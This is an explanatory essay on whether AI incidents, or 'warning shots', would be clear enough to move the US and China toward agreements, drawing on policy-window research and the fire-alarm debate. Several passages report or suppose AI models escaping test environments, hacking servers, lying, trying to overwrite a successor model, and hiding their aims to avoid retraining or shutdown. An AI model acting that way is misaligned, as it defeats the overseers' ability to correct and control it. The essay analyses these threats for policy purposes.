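# Whether AI warning shots would be clear enough to prompt international agreement

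## What a warning shot is and why it matters for an agreement on AI

In debates about artificial intelligence, a warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that shows, or seems to show, that AI could cause far greater harm. Many people who expect AI to become dangerous also expect a warning shot to come first and frighten governments into an international agreement. The agreement could range from a hotline between governments to a treaty that limits the most powerful systems and lets inspectors check compliance. Others think that no warning shot will be clear or early enough to produce an agreement, or that it will set governments against one another.

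The phrase "warning shot" comes from soldiers and police officers, who fire one to make somebody stop before they shoot to hit. The metaphor is loose, because an AI accident isn't a deliberate warning to governments, and an event can kill people and still count as a warning of something worse.

Some writers define a warning shot by its effect. *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, a question Daniel Kokotajlo posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2020, defines it as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers, substantially more worried about existential risks from AI. To meet Kokotajlo's standard, the event had to change the minds of more than half of the sceptics. One respondent thought this standard was so high that COVID-19 would probably not meet it as a warning about worse pandemics.

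Defining a warning shot by its effect settles the dispute by wording, because an event that left governments unmoved would not count as one. It is better to define the event by what it shows and leave the response open. In *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, Oliver Guest of the research group Rethink Priorities calls the response a risk awareness moment, a point after which concern is so high that extreme measures "become possible, though not inevitable". An accident might not lead to such a moment, and a book could bring one about without any accident.

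A clear warning is a warning shot that the main governments all interpret as evidence of a danger from AI itself. Most incidents fall far short of that. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit record, has collected more than 1,200 harms and near misses since November 2020, according to CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*. Hardly anyone has treated more than a few of them as signs of a coming catastrophe.

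### Four kinds of event

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) divides events by whether harm occurred, using "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential danger. The hazard category is so wide that the OECD's monitor includes a public appeal about future weapons in it (*UN and Red Cross Urge Global Regulation of Autonomous AI Weapons*, 2026). To judge a warning, it is more useful to ask what happened and whether anyone intended it.

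An accident is harm that nobody intended. The accidents that worry safety researchers most involve loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised and they cannot promptly stop it. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, expects loss of control to happen gradually. IST's *Q&A* (2026) describes a model that first withholds information, then misleads people, then acts against their intentions, while appearing normal most of the time. The *Q&A* proposes five levels of severity, with level four beginning when people may no longer be able to reverse what has happened.

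A recent candidate for a warning shot came in June 2026, when an OpenAI model hacked into Australian government servers. The news broke in September, on the second day of Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *US v China* (2026), an opinion piece in The Straits Times, argued that the breach raised the prospect, for the first time, of hostile acts by AI with no political decision behind them. Whether it was a loss of control in the strict sense depends on how quickly OpenAI could have stopped the model, which is the sort of detail that headlines leave out.

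Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with the help of AI, such as a terrorist's engineered virus or a criminal's attack on a power grid. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the AI Risk Repository, an incident tracker, attributed 211 of its 370 incidents in 2025 to malicious actors. The natural remedy for misuse is to keep AI away from the wrong people, so a government could be alarmed by an attack and still conclude that its own laboratories should develop AI faster.

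In a near miss, harm almost happens. In spring 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) retells CNN's account of how this happened. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's manifest, then used AI to write up the findings in a report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review exposed the mistake. A source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war", a remark also noted in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026). The public heard about it only in September.

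Finally, a demonstration of capability harms nobody. Researchers test a model and find that it can do something alarming, or a company releases one that does. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists several cases. One OpenAI model hacked its way to victory in a security contest, and a later variant lied and tried to overwrite the model meant to succeed it. The supplement describes the public response as "a collective shrug". Demonstrations are also weak as warnings because a capability that frightens a safety researcher may look like a good investment to a defence ministry.

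People who argue about warning shots often mean only some of these kinds. *Preparing for a warning shot*, for instance, counts only public displays of misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. That excludes misuse and also the Chinese ship, because the chatbot in that case only made a mistake.

### Why people look to such events

The harms that people fear most from AI, such as an AI system taking over a country or killing a large part of humanity, have never happened. Officials therefore have arguments and forecasts about such disasters, but no record of them. The gravest fears concern superintelligence, which is AI much more capable than humans at almost all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it yet.

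US President Donald Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Chinese President Xi Jinping has more cautiously said that the technology must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that compares AI with nuclear weapons, reports a contrast between the present lack of international consensus on AI risks and the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945. The bombing had shown that one bomb could destroy a city, so people did not have to rely on a forecast to believe it.

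An agreement, meanwhile, would impose burdens now. Guest counts measures as extreme if people would see them as very burdensome, with costs in the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The leading countries also fear losing their lead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which attackers were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Anyone who thinks this way will see a limit on American AI as giving up security today for protection against something that may never happen. People who put their hopes in a warning shot expect it to change that judgement by making the harm look real.

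*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an article on global AI governance, finds that governments react to AI's threats and opportunities rather than anticipating them. It cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as proof that governments can sometimes move quickly. Its counterexample is climate change, a slow-moving crisis on which scientists broadly agree but governments still struggle to act. Good evidence is therefore not enough by itself. Whether a sudden shock would get governments to act depends on several things going right in a row.

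### Five links between an event and an agreement

1. **Timing.** The event happens early enough for governments to act on it. Kokotajlo saw only a narrow range of ability between an AI too weak to do frightening damage and one too strong to fail if it tried to take over. A respondent objected that an AI need not seize a country to scare people; killing plenty of them would do.

2. **Notice.** The public and the people in power pay attention. Near misses do badly here, says the policy writer Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, because few of them make national headlines. Secrecy adds to the problem, as the months of silence about the Chinese ship show.

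3. **Attribution.** People see AI as the cause. Investigators have to establish who or what brought the event about and what part AI played in it, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that it may be unclear whether to blame the system or its user, owner or manufacturer. An AI-assisted cyberattack can also look like the work of an unusually good team of hackers, so AI's part in it may emerge only after the public has moved on.

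4. **Shared restraint.** Rival governments both take the event as a reason to hold back. It is not enough for each to be frightened, since a frightened government may start racing, that is, developing AI faster and with less caution for fear that its rival will get ahead. At the UN Security Council in September 2026 the United States rejected international controls on AI while China called for shared governance, as The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported.

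5. **A workable agreement.** Somebody has a proposal ready that governments could adopt before attention fades, during what political scientists call a policy window. It has to deal with mistrust too. Guest notes that the United States and China might both want to regulate the training of new models and still fail to do so, because each would worry that the other would cheat.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) tells a hypothetical success story in which governments recognise that a particular AI system is a major problem, shut it down and delete every copy. They then see this "warning shot" as an early sign of much larger trouble. The report also describes a deal that could follow, in which countries limit the size of new training runs (the computations that produce AI models) and check that the other side is doing the same. It offers these stories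 as plausible futures, not predictions.

Every link has to hold, so moderate doubts about each one add up. If, for illustration, each of the five links has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the whole chain has about a 33% chance of holding (0.8⁵). If each link has a 60% chance, that falls to about 8% (0.6⁵).

Many incidents would give governments many chances to reach an agreement, but those chances would not be independent. If they were, ten tries with an 8% chance each would give a 57% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57). The rivalry that prevented agreement after one incident will probably still be there after the next, and people may get used to incidents. Later tries could also be more likely to succeed, if an early incident leaves behind a working institution or a public that knows what to look for.

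### A ladder of agreements

How strong the chain has to be depends on what kind of agreement one is hoping for.

| Rung | What governments commit to | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|
| Contact channel | Talking to each other when an AI incident occurs | A shared wish to avoid misunderstandings |
| Joint statement | A principle, declared in public | Agreement on a form of words |
| Shared standards | Common definitions, reporting thresholds and methods of investigation | Some openness about their own failures |
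| Binding limits with verification | Ceilings on what anyone may build, with checks | Giving up a possible advantage and accepting scrutiny |

Governments have already reached weaker forms of agreement. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Joint statements date back to at least 2023 (Lawless, *Countries at UK summit vow to tackle AI’s ‘catastrophic’ risks*, 2023).

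Aviation offers a model for shared standards, with an international rule that requires near misses to be investigated without assigning blame. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) draws on that rule and uses real cases to test whether criteria for escalating AI incidents catch the ones they should.

The top rung is much harder to reach. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reported that states at the 2024 talks on autonomous weapons had still not agreed on a definition of the weapons, after more than a decade of negotiation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a gradual path that starts with a declaration by the American and Chinese leaders and adds other countries later. The declaration would include a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on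 critical infrastructure.

A hotline may not lead to a treaty, though, because a government that has one may feel that it has dealt with the problem. At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Trump agreed with Xi, by Bessent's account, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But at the same summit he opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Two people who disagree about whether warning shots prompt agreement may therefore both be right, if one is thinking of hotlines and the other of treaties.

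### Three views, and what hangs on them

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a clear warning will probably not come in time, because an AI able to cause the worst harm would not first make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. A more hopeful view is that AI will fail visibly and often enough to move governments while they can still act. *Preparing for a warning shot* partly supports this view, arguing that the assumption that no meaningful warning would come is weaker than it used to be. A third view is that the incidents will come but will lead to partisan dispute, blame of rivals and faster racing. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* raises a related concern, that people can now reframe or dismiss a warning that might once have united a nation.

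Governments must decide whether to start bargaining now or wait until the danger is plain. The international lawyers Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, think that technology leaders' warnings already call for urgent legal work. If a clear warning is likely to arrive with time to spare, governments lose little by waiting and will know better what they need to restrict. Otherwise, they may miss their only chance to agree.

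## The case that no clear warning will come in time

In October 2017, five years before the release of ChatGPT, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay against waiting for a sign that dangerous AI is near. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can. Many researchers at the time thought AGI was so far off that nobody could usefully work on its safety yet. Yudkowsky argued that they were in practice waiting for some unspecified event after which everyone would agree that it was time to start, and that no such event would come.

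### Smoke and alarms

Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to react, rather than by giving evidence of a fire. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people walk out when they hear an alarm and hesitate when they see smoke. He attributes the difference to common knowledge. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

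The evidence comes from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students completed a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of those sitting alone, 75% reported it. When a student sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, only 10% did. When three ordinary students sat together, nobody reported the smoke in five of the eight groups, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. If each had been as likely to report it as a student sitting alone, at least one would have done so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), instead of the observed 38%.

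Eight groups is a small sample, but later research on the related question of helping in emergencies found a similar effect. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that people help less when others are present, by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous, probably because the signs were less ambiguous and they recognised a real emergency faster.

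Yudkowsky expects the signs of AGI to stay ambiguous until very late. When a machine does something that people thought required general intelligence, they can always conclude that the task was easier than it looked. That conclusion was mostly right after the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Yudkowsky thought the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo program at the board game Go was stronger evidence about general ability, but anyone could still argue otherwise. AI has since met other supposed milestones, such as passing a Turing test and driving cars, and *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* points out that people did not widely take them as signs that AGI was imminent.

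Experts may not foresee dangerous AI either. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of leading AI researchers for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

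These examples are about when a technology will arrive, not whether it is dangerous. An AI that wins a mathematics medal has shown an ability, while one that tries to break out of a laboratory has also shown that it may use its abilities against its makers, and one might hope that this would be harder to explain away. But Elmore argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Two people can look at the same event, and one will see an attempted escape while the other sees a minor bug that only a fool would treat as a person's scheming.

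### Do people need an alarm?

In *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021) tentatively accepts that people play down danger for fear of looking scared. But Grace doubts that they are waiting for an alarm, or that an alarm would have the effect Yudkowsky expects. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by unconcerned actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing.

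A larger experiment at Brown University supports Grace on this point. *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, a 2016 paper, describes how 150 people each did a dull visual task until a fire alarm went off, half of them in a real laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it. Of the 50 who had no companion, 26 left. Of the 50 whose companion ignored the alarm, 9 left, and of the 50 whose companion walked out, 38 did. All of them heard the alarm, so the alarm alone can't have convinced everyone to leave, and the companion's behavior made a large difference.

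Grace thinks that concern usually grows in steps. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, a second sniffs and says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Each remark makes the next one less embarrassing. Grace believes that worry about the ozone layer and early genetic engineering grew in roughly this way, without a single moment that convinced everyone. Grace concedes that the process is biased towards nonchalance and may not be adequate for AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Beyond fire alarms* was more doubtful, and saw very little evidence that people coordinate well before a risk arrives unless something creates common knowledge first, citing COVID-19 as the main counterexample.

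Grace's reply refutes the idea that people will do nothing until an alarm goes off. Governments have been signing joint statements about AI risk since 2023 without an undeniable event to prompt them. But the reply doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim that the evidence will remain arguable, or the point about common knowledge, which matters more for a treaty than for a fire. Someone who leaves a burning building is safer whatever the others do, but a government that stops developing AI on its own gives up an advantage and may still face the danger from a rival's AI. It therefore wants to know that the rival sees the same danger and knows that others see it too. Concern that grows gradually inside one country doesn't provide that assurance.

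People can also agree that there is a danger but disagree about what to do. Grace imagines a foreign attack on an ally after which everybody says it is time to act, but some want serious talks, others want to flee overseas, and others want to bring out the nuclear weapons.

Grace's observation that people build fire alarms is perhaps the most useful part of the reply for governments. Somebody chose in advance how much smoke would set off the alarm and what people should do when they heard it. Writing such a rule long before an emergency doesn't make anyone look frightened. The severity levels and escalation criteria that researchers have proposed for AI incidents are early attempts at such rules, but they have little force until rival governments agree to act on them.

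### Why the failures people catch will look minor

Unlike a fire, an AI system might hide the signs of danger. Suppose a system has aims that its developers would reject, and understands its situation well enough to know this. It will fail if it pursues those aims openly while the developers can still retrain it or shut it down, but it may succeed if it behaves well until nobody can stop it. More capable systems will understand this better and be better at hiding their aims. The failures that developers catch will therefore come mostly from systems too weak to hide them or to see why they should.

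The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, says, "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." It adds that the harm an AI does need not grow in proportion to its ability. An AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so there may be no stage at which AI is both clearly alarming and still weak enough to be safe.

If this is right, a record of incidents is hard to interpret. If developers catch fewer attempts at deception each year, their training methods may be working, or the systems may have become better at deceiving them. Governments could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same falling numbers.

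The failures that do come to light also tend to look fixable, since the developer can usually announce that it has changed the model. *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts this with NASA's response to the fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967. Engineers traced the probable cause to a wire with worn insulation near a leaky cooling line, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. According to the supplement, AI developers can't trace failures this way because they grow their systems through training rather than designing each part. Instead, they retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. Flattery of users, for instance, was still a problem in August 2025, months after well-publicised cases in which it had contributed to psychosis and suicide. Officials may therefore hear that a problem is under control when nobody knows exactly what it was.

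The concealment argument is weaker than it looks, because it depends on AI passing quickly from being unable to hide its intentions to being too strong to stop. AI abilities are uneven, so a system could be superb at hacking but poor at judging whether it would be caught. A system that expected its developers to replace it soon might also take a chance early, because waiting would gain it nothing. People who expect a useful warning are counting on many clumsy attempts like these.

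### Familiarity, different fears and lost time

Many clumsy attempts could also make people less alarmed by later ones. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* calls this the "Lemoine effect", after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. When an alarm comes too early, on weak evidence, people treat later alarms as old news. If an AI then tries somewhat harder to escape than the last one did, few newspapers will report it. Elmore expects the same when AI may have contributed to somebody's death. People have a confused discussion about whether AI was the cause, then worry less about the next case. On this view, a warning shot works only if the connection between the harm and AI is immediately obvious and people feel it viscerally.

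There is also a logical reason why small incidents change few minds. An event should change somebody's view only to the extent that it is more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. Take a sceptic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and then sees an event five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the sceptic should move to about 5%. If the sceptic had expected AI systems to misbehave in this way whether or not the danger was real, the estimate should hardly move.

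In a forecasting study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people who disagreed about AI risk which findings would change their minds. The sceptics expected to be moved most by a report from an evaluation group that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, which would raise their estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would raise it only to 0.25%. That figure may be low partly because they assumed that the public would react strongly to so many deaths and make the world safer.

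Different events also frighten different people. Safety researchers would be most alarmed to catch a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the laboratory, or sabotaging the measures meant to contain it. A national-security official may see that as an odd malfunction that the company caught and fixed, and is more likely to worry about AI that can design a new weapon of mass destruction, break into the power grid or give a rival's armed forces a sudden advantage. If AI-written software let one drone defeat ten others with the same hardware, defence ministries would want that software as much as they feared it.

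An event that convinced both groups might come too late. One researcher, asked what would make them more worried, said an AI would have to take control of a data centre. An AI that could take and keep that control might already be impossible to stop. It can also become too late to prevent a disaster long before it happens, while everything still seems to be going well. The more capable an AI must be to cause an undeniable event, the less time there seems to be to respond afterwards.

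An international agreement depends on how much time there is between the convincing event and the point when it is too late to act. If the gap is one year and negotiations take three, or drag on like the talks on autonomous weapons, even a clear event would not help. Yudkowsky expects the signs to become blatant only "very soon before the end", and expects some experts to keep disagreeing even then. This is the hardest part of the case to test because nobody knows how long the gap will be. Governments can also take smaller steps faster than they can agree on treaties, and in a real emergency two leaders could order their companies to stop within days. But an improvised halt might not last, because neither side could check whether the other was complying.

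### Eight tests for a warning shot

In 2026, researchers who favour halting the development of more capable general AI proposed eight criteria that a warning shot would have to meet to lead to effective action against superintelligence. The criteria divide the path from event to agreement into smaller steps than the five links do, and they show where a particular kind of event would fail.

| Criterion | What it requires | AI-assisted pandemic | AI-assisted attack on infrastructure |
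|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event actually happens | Plausible | Yes |
| Timely | Governments can still prevent the worst afterwards | Doubtful | Probably |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression on people | Yes | Yes, if daily life stops |
| Sudden | It happens fast enough for society to have "a moment" | Yes | Doubtful |
| Unexpected | It falls outside what people had thought plausible | Yes | Doubtful |
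| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it, rightly or wrongly | Probably not | Probably |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Probably not | Probably not |
| Response available | A credible policy has advocates ready to push it | Depends on preparation | Depends on preparation |

The first warning shot people imagine is often a pandemic caused by a terrorist who used AI to make a virus. AI has already increased the number of people who could do dangerous work on pathogens, and the safeguards against it are imperfect. Such a pandemic would be shocking enough to prompt an agreement, but if it were severe, it might use up the time governments needed to negotiate one. Officials would be busy with hospitals and lockdowns for months or years, while AI developers, who can mostly work from home, carried on.

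It would also be hard to show that AI was involved. Scientists still disagree about how COVID-19 originated and where the 1918 influenza began. Even if they proved that someone had made the new virus on purpose, they would have to show that AI had made a real difference, and a virus may carry no trace of the software its maker consulted. An AI company could search its records, but it may keep only the conversations its safeguards flag as dangerous for long, and safeguards that failed to stop the misuse may well have failed to flag it. The company might also prefer not to disclose what it found. If the attacker ran a freely available model on a private computer, no company would have records of the conversations.

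This part of the argument is weaker for a deliberate attack than for a disease of unknown origin. Terrorists sometimes claim responsibility, and police who find the attackers may also find their computers. Investigators could then connect AI to the pandemic even if virologists could not, though perhaps only years later.

The lack of a backlash is a more serious problem. AI would probably help to develop the vaccines and screen orders for synthetic DNA, so many people would see it as part of the solution. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines two ways AI companies might use the catastrophe to argue for faster progress. They might say that the danger had always been AI in the wrong hands, so they must hurry to build better AI for defending against pandemics. Or they might say that the terrorist could trick the model only because it was too stupid to notice, so they need to build a more intelligent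 one.

Hackers have disrupted essential services for years without AI. In 2015 an attack on three Ukrainian electricity companies cut off about 230,000 people for a few hours, but it made little lasting impression outside the security world. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, was less sophisticated. Criminals locked the company's billing systems and collected a $4.4 million ransom without ever touching the pipeline's controls. But the public noticed because the attack interrupted daily life. The company halted the flow of fuel, drivers queued and bought in panic, and the White House stepped in.

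AI's part in such an attack would probably be easier to establish than its part in a pandemic. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic discovered and partly disrupted a hacking operation in which an AI agent had done most of the work. Because Anthropic had made the model, it could say what had happened. In a later breach of nine Mexican government agencies, code changed faster than people could have written it. Investigators may not always get such clear clues, but they would at least know where to look for them.

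An attack on power or water systems would surprise hardly anyone, because experts have warned of such attacks for years and films have shown them many times. If attacks become slightly more frequent and more damaging each year, there may never be a single one that prompts governments to respond. To stand out, an attack would have to do far more damage than earlier ones, or involve AI doing something that people had thought impossible.

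Here too, people might blame something other than AI. After the 2025 operation, Anthropic argued that the same abilities that made its model useful to hackers made it crucial for defending against them. Most governments will find that persuasive, at least at first. If a hostile state carried out the attack, it would probably do so during a wider crisis, and people would be angry at that state and not at the technology. The public would be likely to lose patience with the advice to use more AI only if AI-assisted defence kept failing and the power cuts continued.

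Both events could therefore be terrible and still not lead to limits on AI. The researchers who proposed the criteria concluded only that a useful warning might well never come. They also named mass unemployment, a stock market crash and an AI that escapes human control as possible warnings, but did not assess them against the criteria. An escaped AI would do much better on attribution, since there might be no terrorist or foreign government to blame instead, but it might do worse on timing.

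The researchers also set a demanding standard, counting a warning shot as a success only if it leads to restraints that substantially reduce the risk from superintelligence. Meeting that standard may well require a public backlash. But two governments could set up a hotline after an attack on a power grid without any hostility to AI, because each feared blaming the other by mistake. The eight criteria are therefore a strong reason to doubt that the next disaster will lead to a treaty, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it will lead to more modest agreements, such as a hotline.

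### What the pessimists concede

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers "Maybe" to the question of whether there will be warning shots. It says that a minor disaster could turn the public against AI, and that a technical advance could do the same without a disaster if AI systems began to take the initiative in ways that frightened people.

The supplement gives a precedent for a strong reaction to the wrong event. After terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan organised the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq. Some American officials had already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an excuse. Politicians might likewise use a small accident with a weak AI to ban superintelligence, even though it showed little about superintelligence.

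This is a large concession, because it means that even an unclear warning could have an effect if the right people were ready to use it. But people with other plans can use it too, including those who want their country to develop AI faster. Also, one government and a few allies chose to invade Iraq despite the objections of other major powers, whereas an agreement on AI would need people in rival governments who were ready with compatible plans at the same time. The supplement therefore says that such people would have to be in place in governments around the world before the event.

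## The case that incidents will move governments to act

People who put their hopes in warning shots generally expect an accident to give politicians and officials an opportunity to negotiate a treaty. Political scientists have studied such opportunities since the 1980s, mostly in fields unrelated to AI.

### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon published the best-known account of when governments adopt new policies in 1984. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises it as three "streams" that run through politics more or less independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something governments should deal with. In the policy stream, experts work out proposals and argue about whether they are feasible. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and changes in the public mood. A policy has a good chance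 only when all three come together, for a short period that Kingdon called a policy window.

An accident mainly affects the problem stream. It doesn't supply a proposal, and attention usually fades before anyone can write one. Someone therefore has to have a proposal ready beforehand and push for it at the right moment. Kingdon calls people who do this policy entrepreneurs, and many policy windows close before they make progress.

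A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that puts a problem on the political agenda. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States to find out which events change policy. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the damage was plainly visible, and public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results. Its effects were intangible, and nuclear power was already highly polarised.

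Earthquakes and hurricanes both destroy buildings and kill people, but witnesses at congressional hearings discussed them differently. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on Birkland's research, his model explains attention to a disaster by media coverage, deaths and damage, the scope of the disaster, how many people speak up about it, and their attitudes to existing policy. The model worked better for earthquakes than for hurricanes. At hearings that weren't about a particular earthquake, witnesses mostly discussed the federal programme for reducing earthquake hazards. Hurricane witnesses mostly discussed disaster relief, whether or not the hearing was about a particular storm. Apparently, there was a community of people with ideas about limiting the harm from future earthquakes, whereas the people involved in hurricane policy mainly needed help after the last storm.

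Birkland concluded that focusing events don't automatically open policy windows. According to Signé, whether they do depends on whether the public is already interested in the field, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise.

AI does fairly well on the last of these, since plenty of people have proposals. In July 2025 China became the first major power to formally propose a dedicated international institution for AI. A post on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog compares that proposal with the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

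But opponents of regulation can organise too, and they responded to one incident at least as quickly as safety campaigners did. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Three days later, many AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by the following Monday, dozens of companies led by Nvidia had formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyberdefence.

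The kind of harm may also matter. Signé cites a 2024 finding by Schiff that public attention to AI on social media influenced Congress's agenda when people discussed the economy, but not when they discussed ethics. A market crash or mass layoffs might therefore move legislators more than an escape from a laboratory would, though this is a guess, since Schiff studied online discussion rather than accidents.

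This research has two further limits as evidence about a treaty. Getting a problem onto the agenda is only the first step, and some of Kingdon's successors describe a separate "decision window" in which a proposal still has to survive bargaining and vetoes. Birkland also studied only one country, whereas an agreement between the United States and China needs a window in both capitals at the same time.

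### Three ways an incident could help

The simplest way an incident could move governments to act is by changing beliefs. After OpenAI's disclosure, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if developers couldn't contain this one. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes him calling the incident an important wake-up call. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford stressed that nobody had used the AI as a weapon and that "the AI itself was the attacker", according to Common Dreams. An official who had thought AI was dangerous only in the wrong hands would have a reason to reconsider.

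Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute did not accept that lesson. She objected to words like "rogue" because the models were pursuing a task people had given them, with a faulty reward function and the access they needed. Her account could still persuade an official to demand better engineering, but it gives much less reason to fear superintelligence.

An incident can also give leaders political cover to act, even if it changes nobody's mind. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has warned about AI for years, told NDTV that heads of AI companies say in private that they wish they could stop. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell says the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both said publicly that they want to stop, but only if everyone else does. A president or minister may be in a similar position, worried about AI but unwilling to be the one who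 held the country back. After a frightening incident, that leader can say circumstances have changed.

The Exxon Valdez spill probably worked partly by giving politicians cover to act. Congress had been arguing about oil spills for fourteen years, so its members must have already known that spills happened. Cover can work quickly because leaders don't have to learn about the problem first, but it helps only if they already want limits on AI.

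Finally, an incident can show each government that the others are alarmed. This is the common knowledge that Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm creates, and a simple game shows why it could matter so much. Suppose that each of two governments values the possible outcomes as follows:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **It races** | 7 | 4 |

If a government thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* to it and racing is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Holding back is better if *p* is more than 4/7, or about 57%. Two governments that would prefer a joint halt will therefore race if each thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other will hold back. If an incident visibly frightens both, and each raises its estimate to 60%, both should hold back, even if neither has learned anything new about AI.

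This depends on the 7, though. If a government thinks that racing ahead while its rival holds back is worth 12 instead, then racing is better for any value of *p*, and knowing that the rival is frightened makes racing more tempting. Before such a government would hold back, the incident would have to convince it that getting to superintelligence first is dangerous for the winner too.

Governments publicly signalled some alarm in September 2026, when world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, published by the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions. At the Security Council that month, however, the United States rejected international controls. US restraint would reassure other governments the most, so the speeches can't have raised anybody's *p*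 by much.

### ChatGPT as a small precedent

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had 100 million users within about two months. It was a demonstration of capability rather than a disaster, but it made AI a subject for heads of government. Thousands of people signed open letters about the risks. In October 2023 the Biden administration issued an executive order on AI, in November Britain hosted a global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and in December European Union policymakers agreed on new transparency rules, according to a 2024 Just Security podcast. Britain, the United States and several other countries also set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models.

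The United States and China, the two main rivals, both signed the Bletchley declaration about a year after ChatGPT was released. But neither the declaration nor anything else the two countries agreed on in response to ChatGPT was binding, and President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. The response to ChatGPT reached the second rung on the ladder of agreements, and the safety institutes gave governments some of the technical staff they would need for the third.

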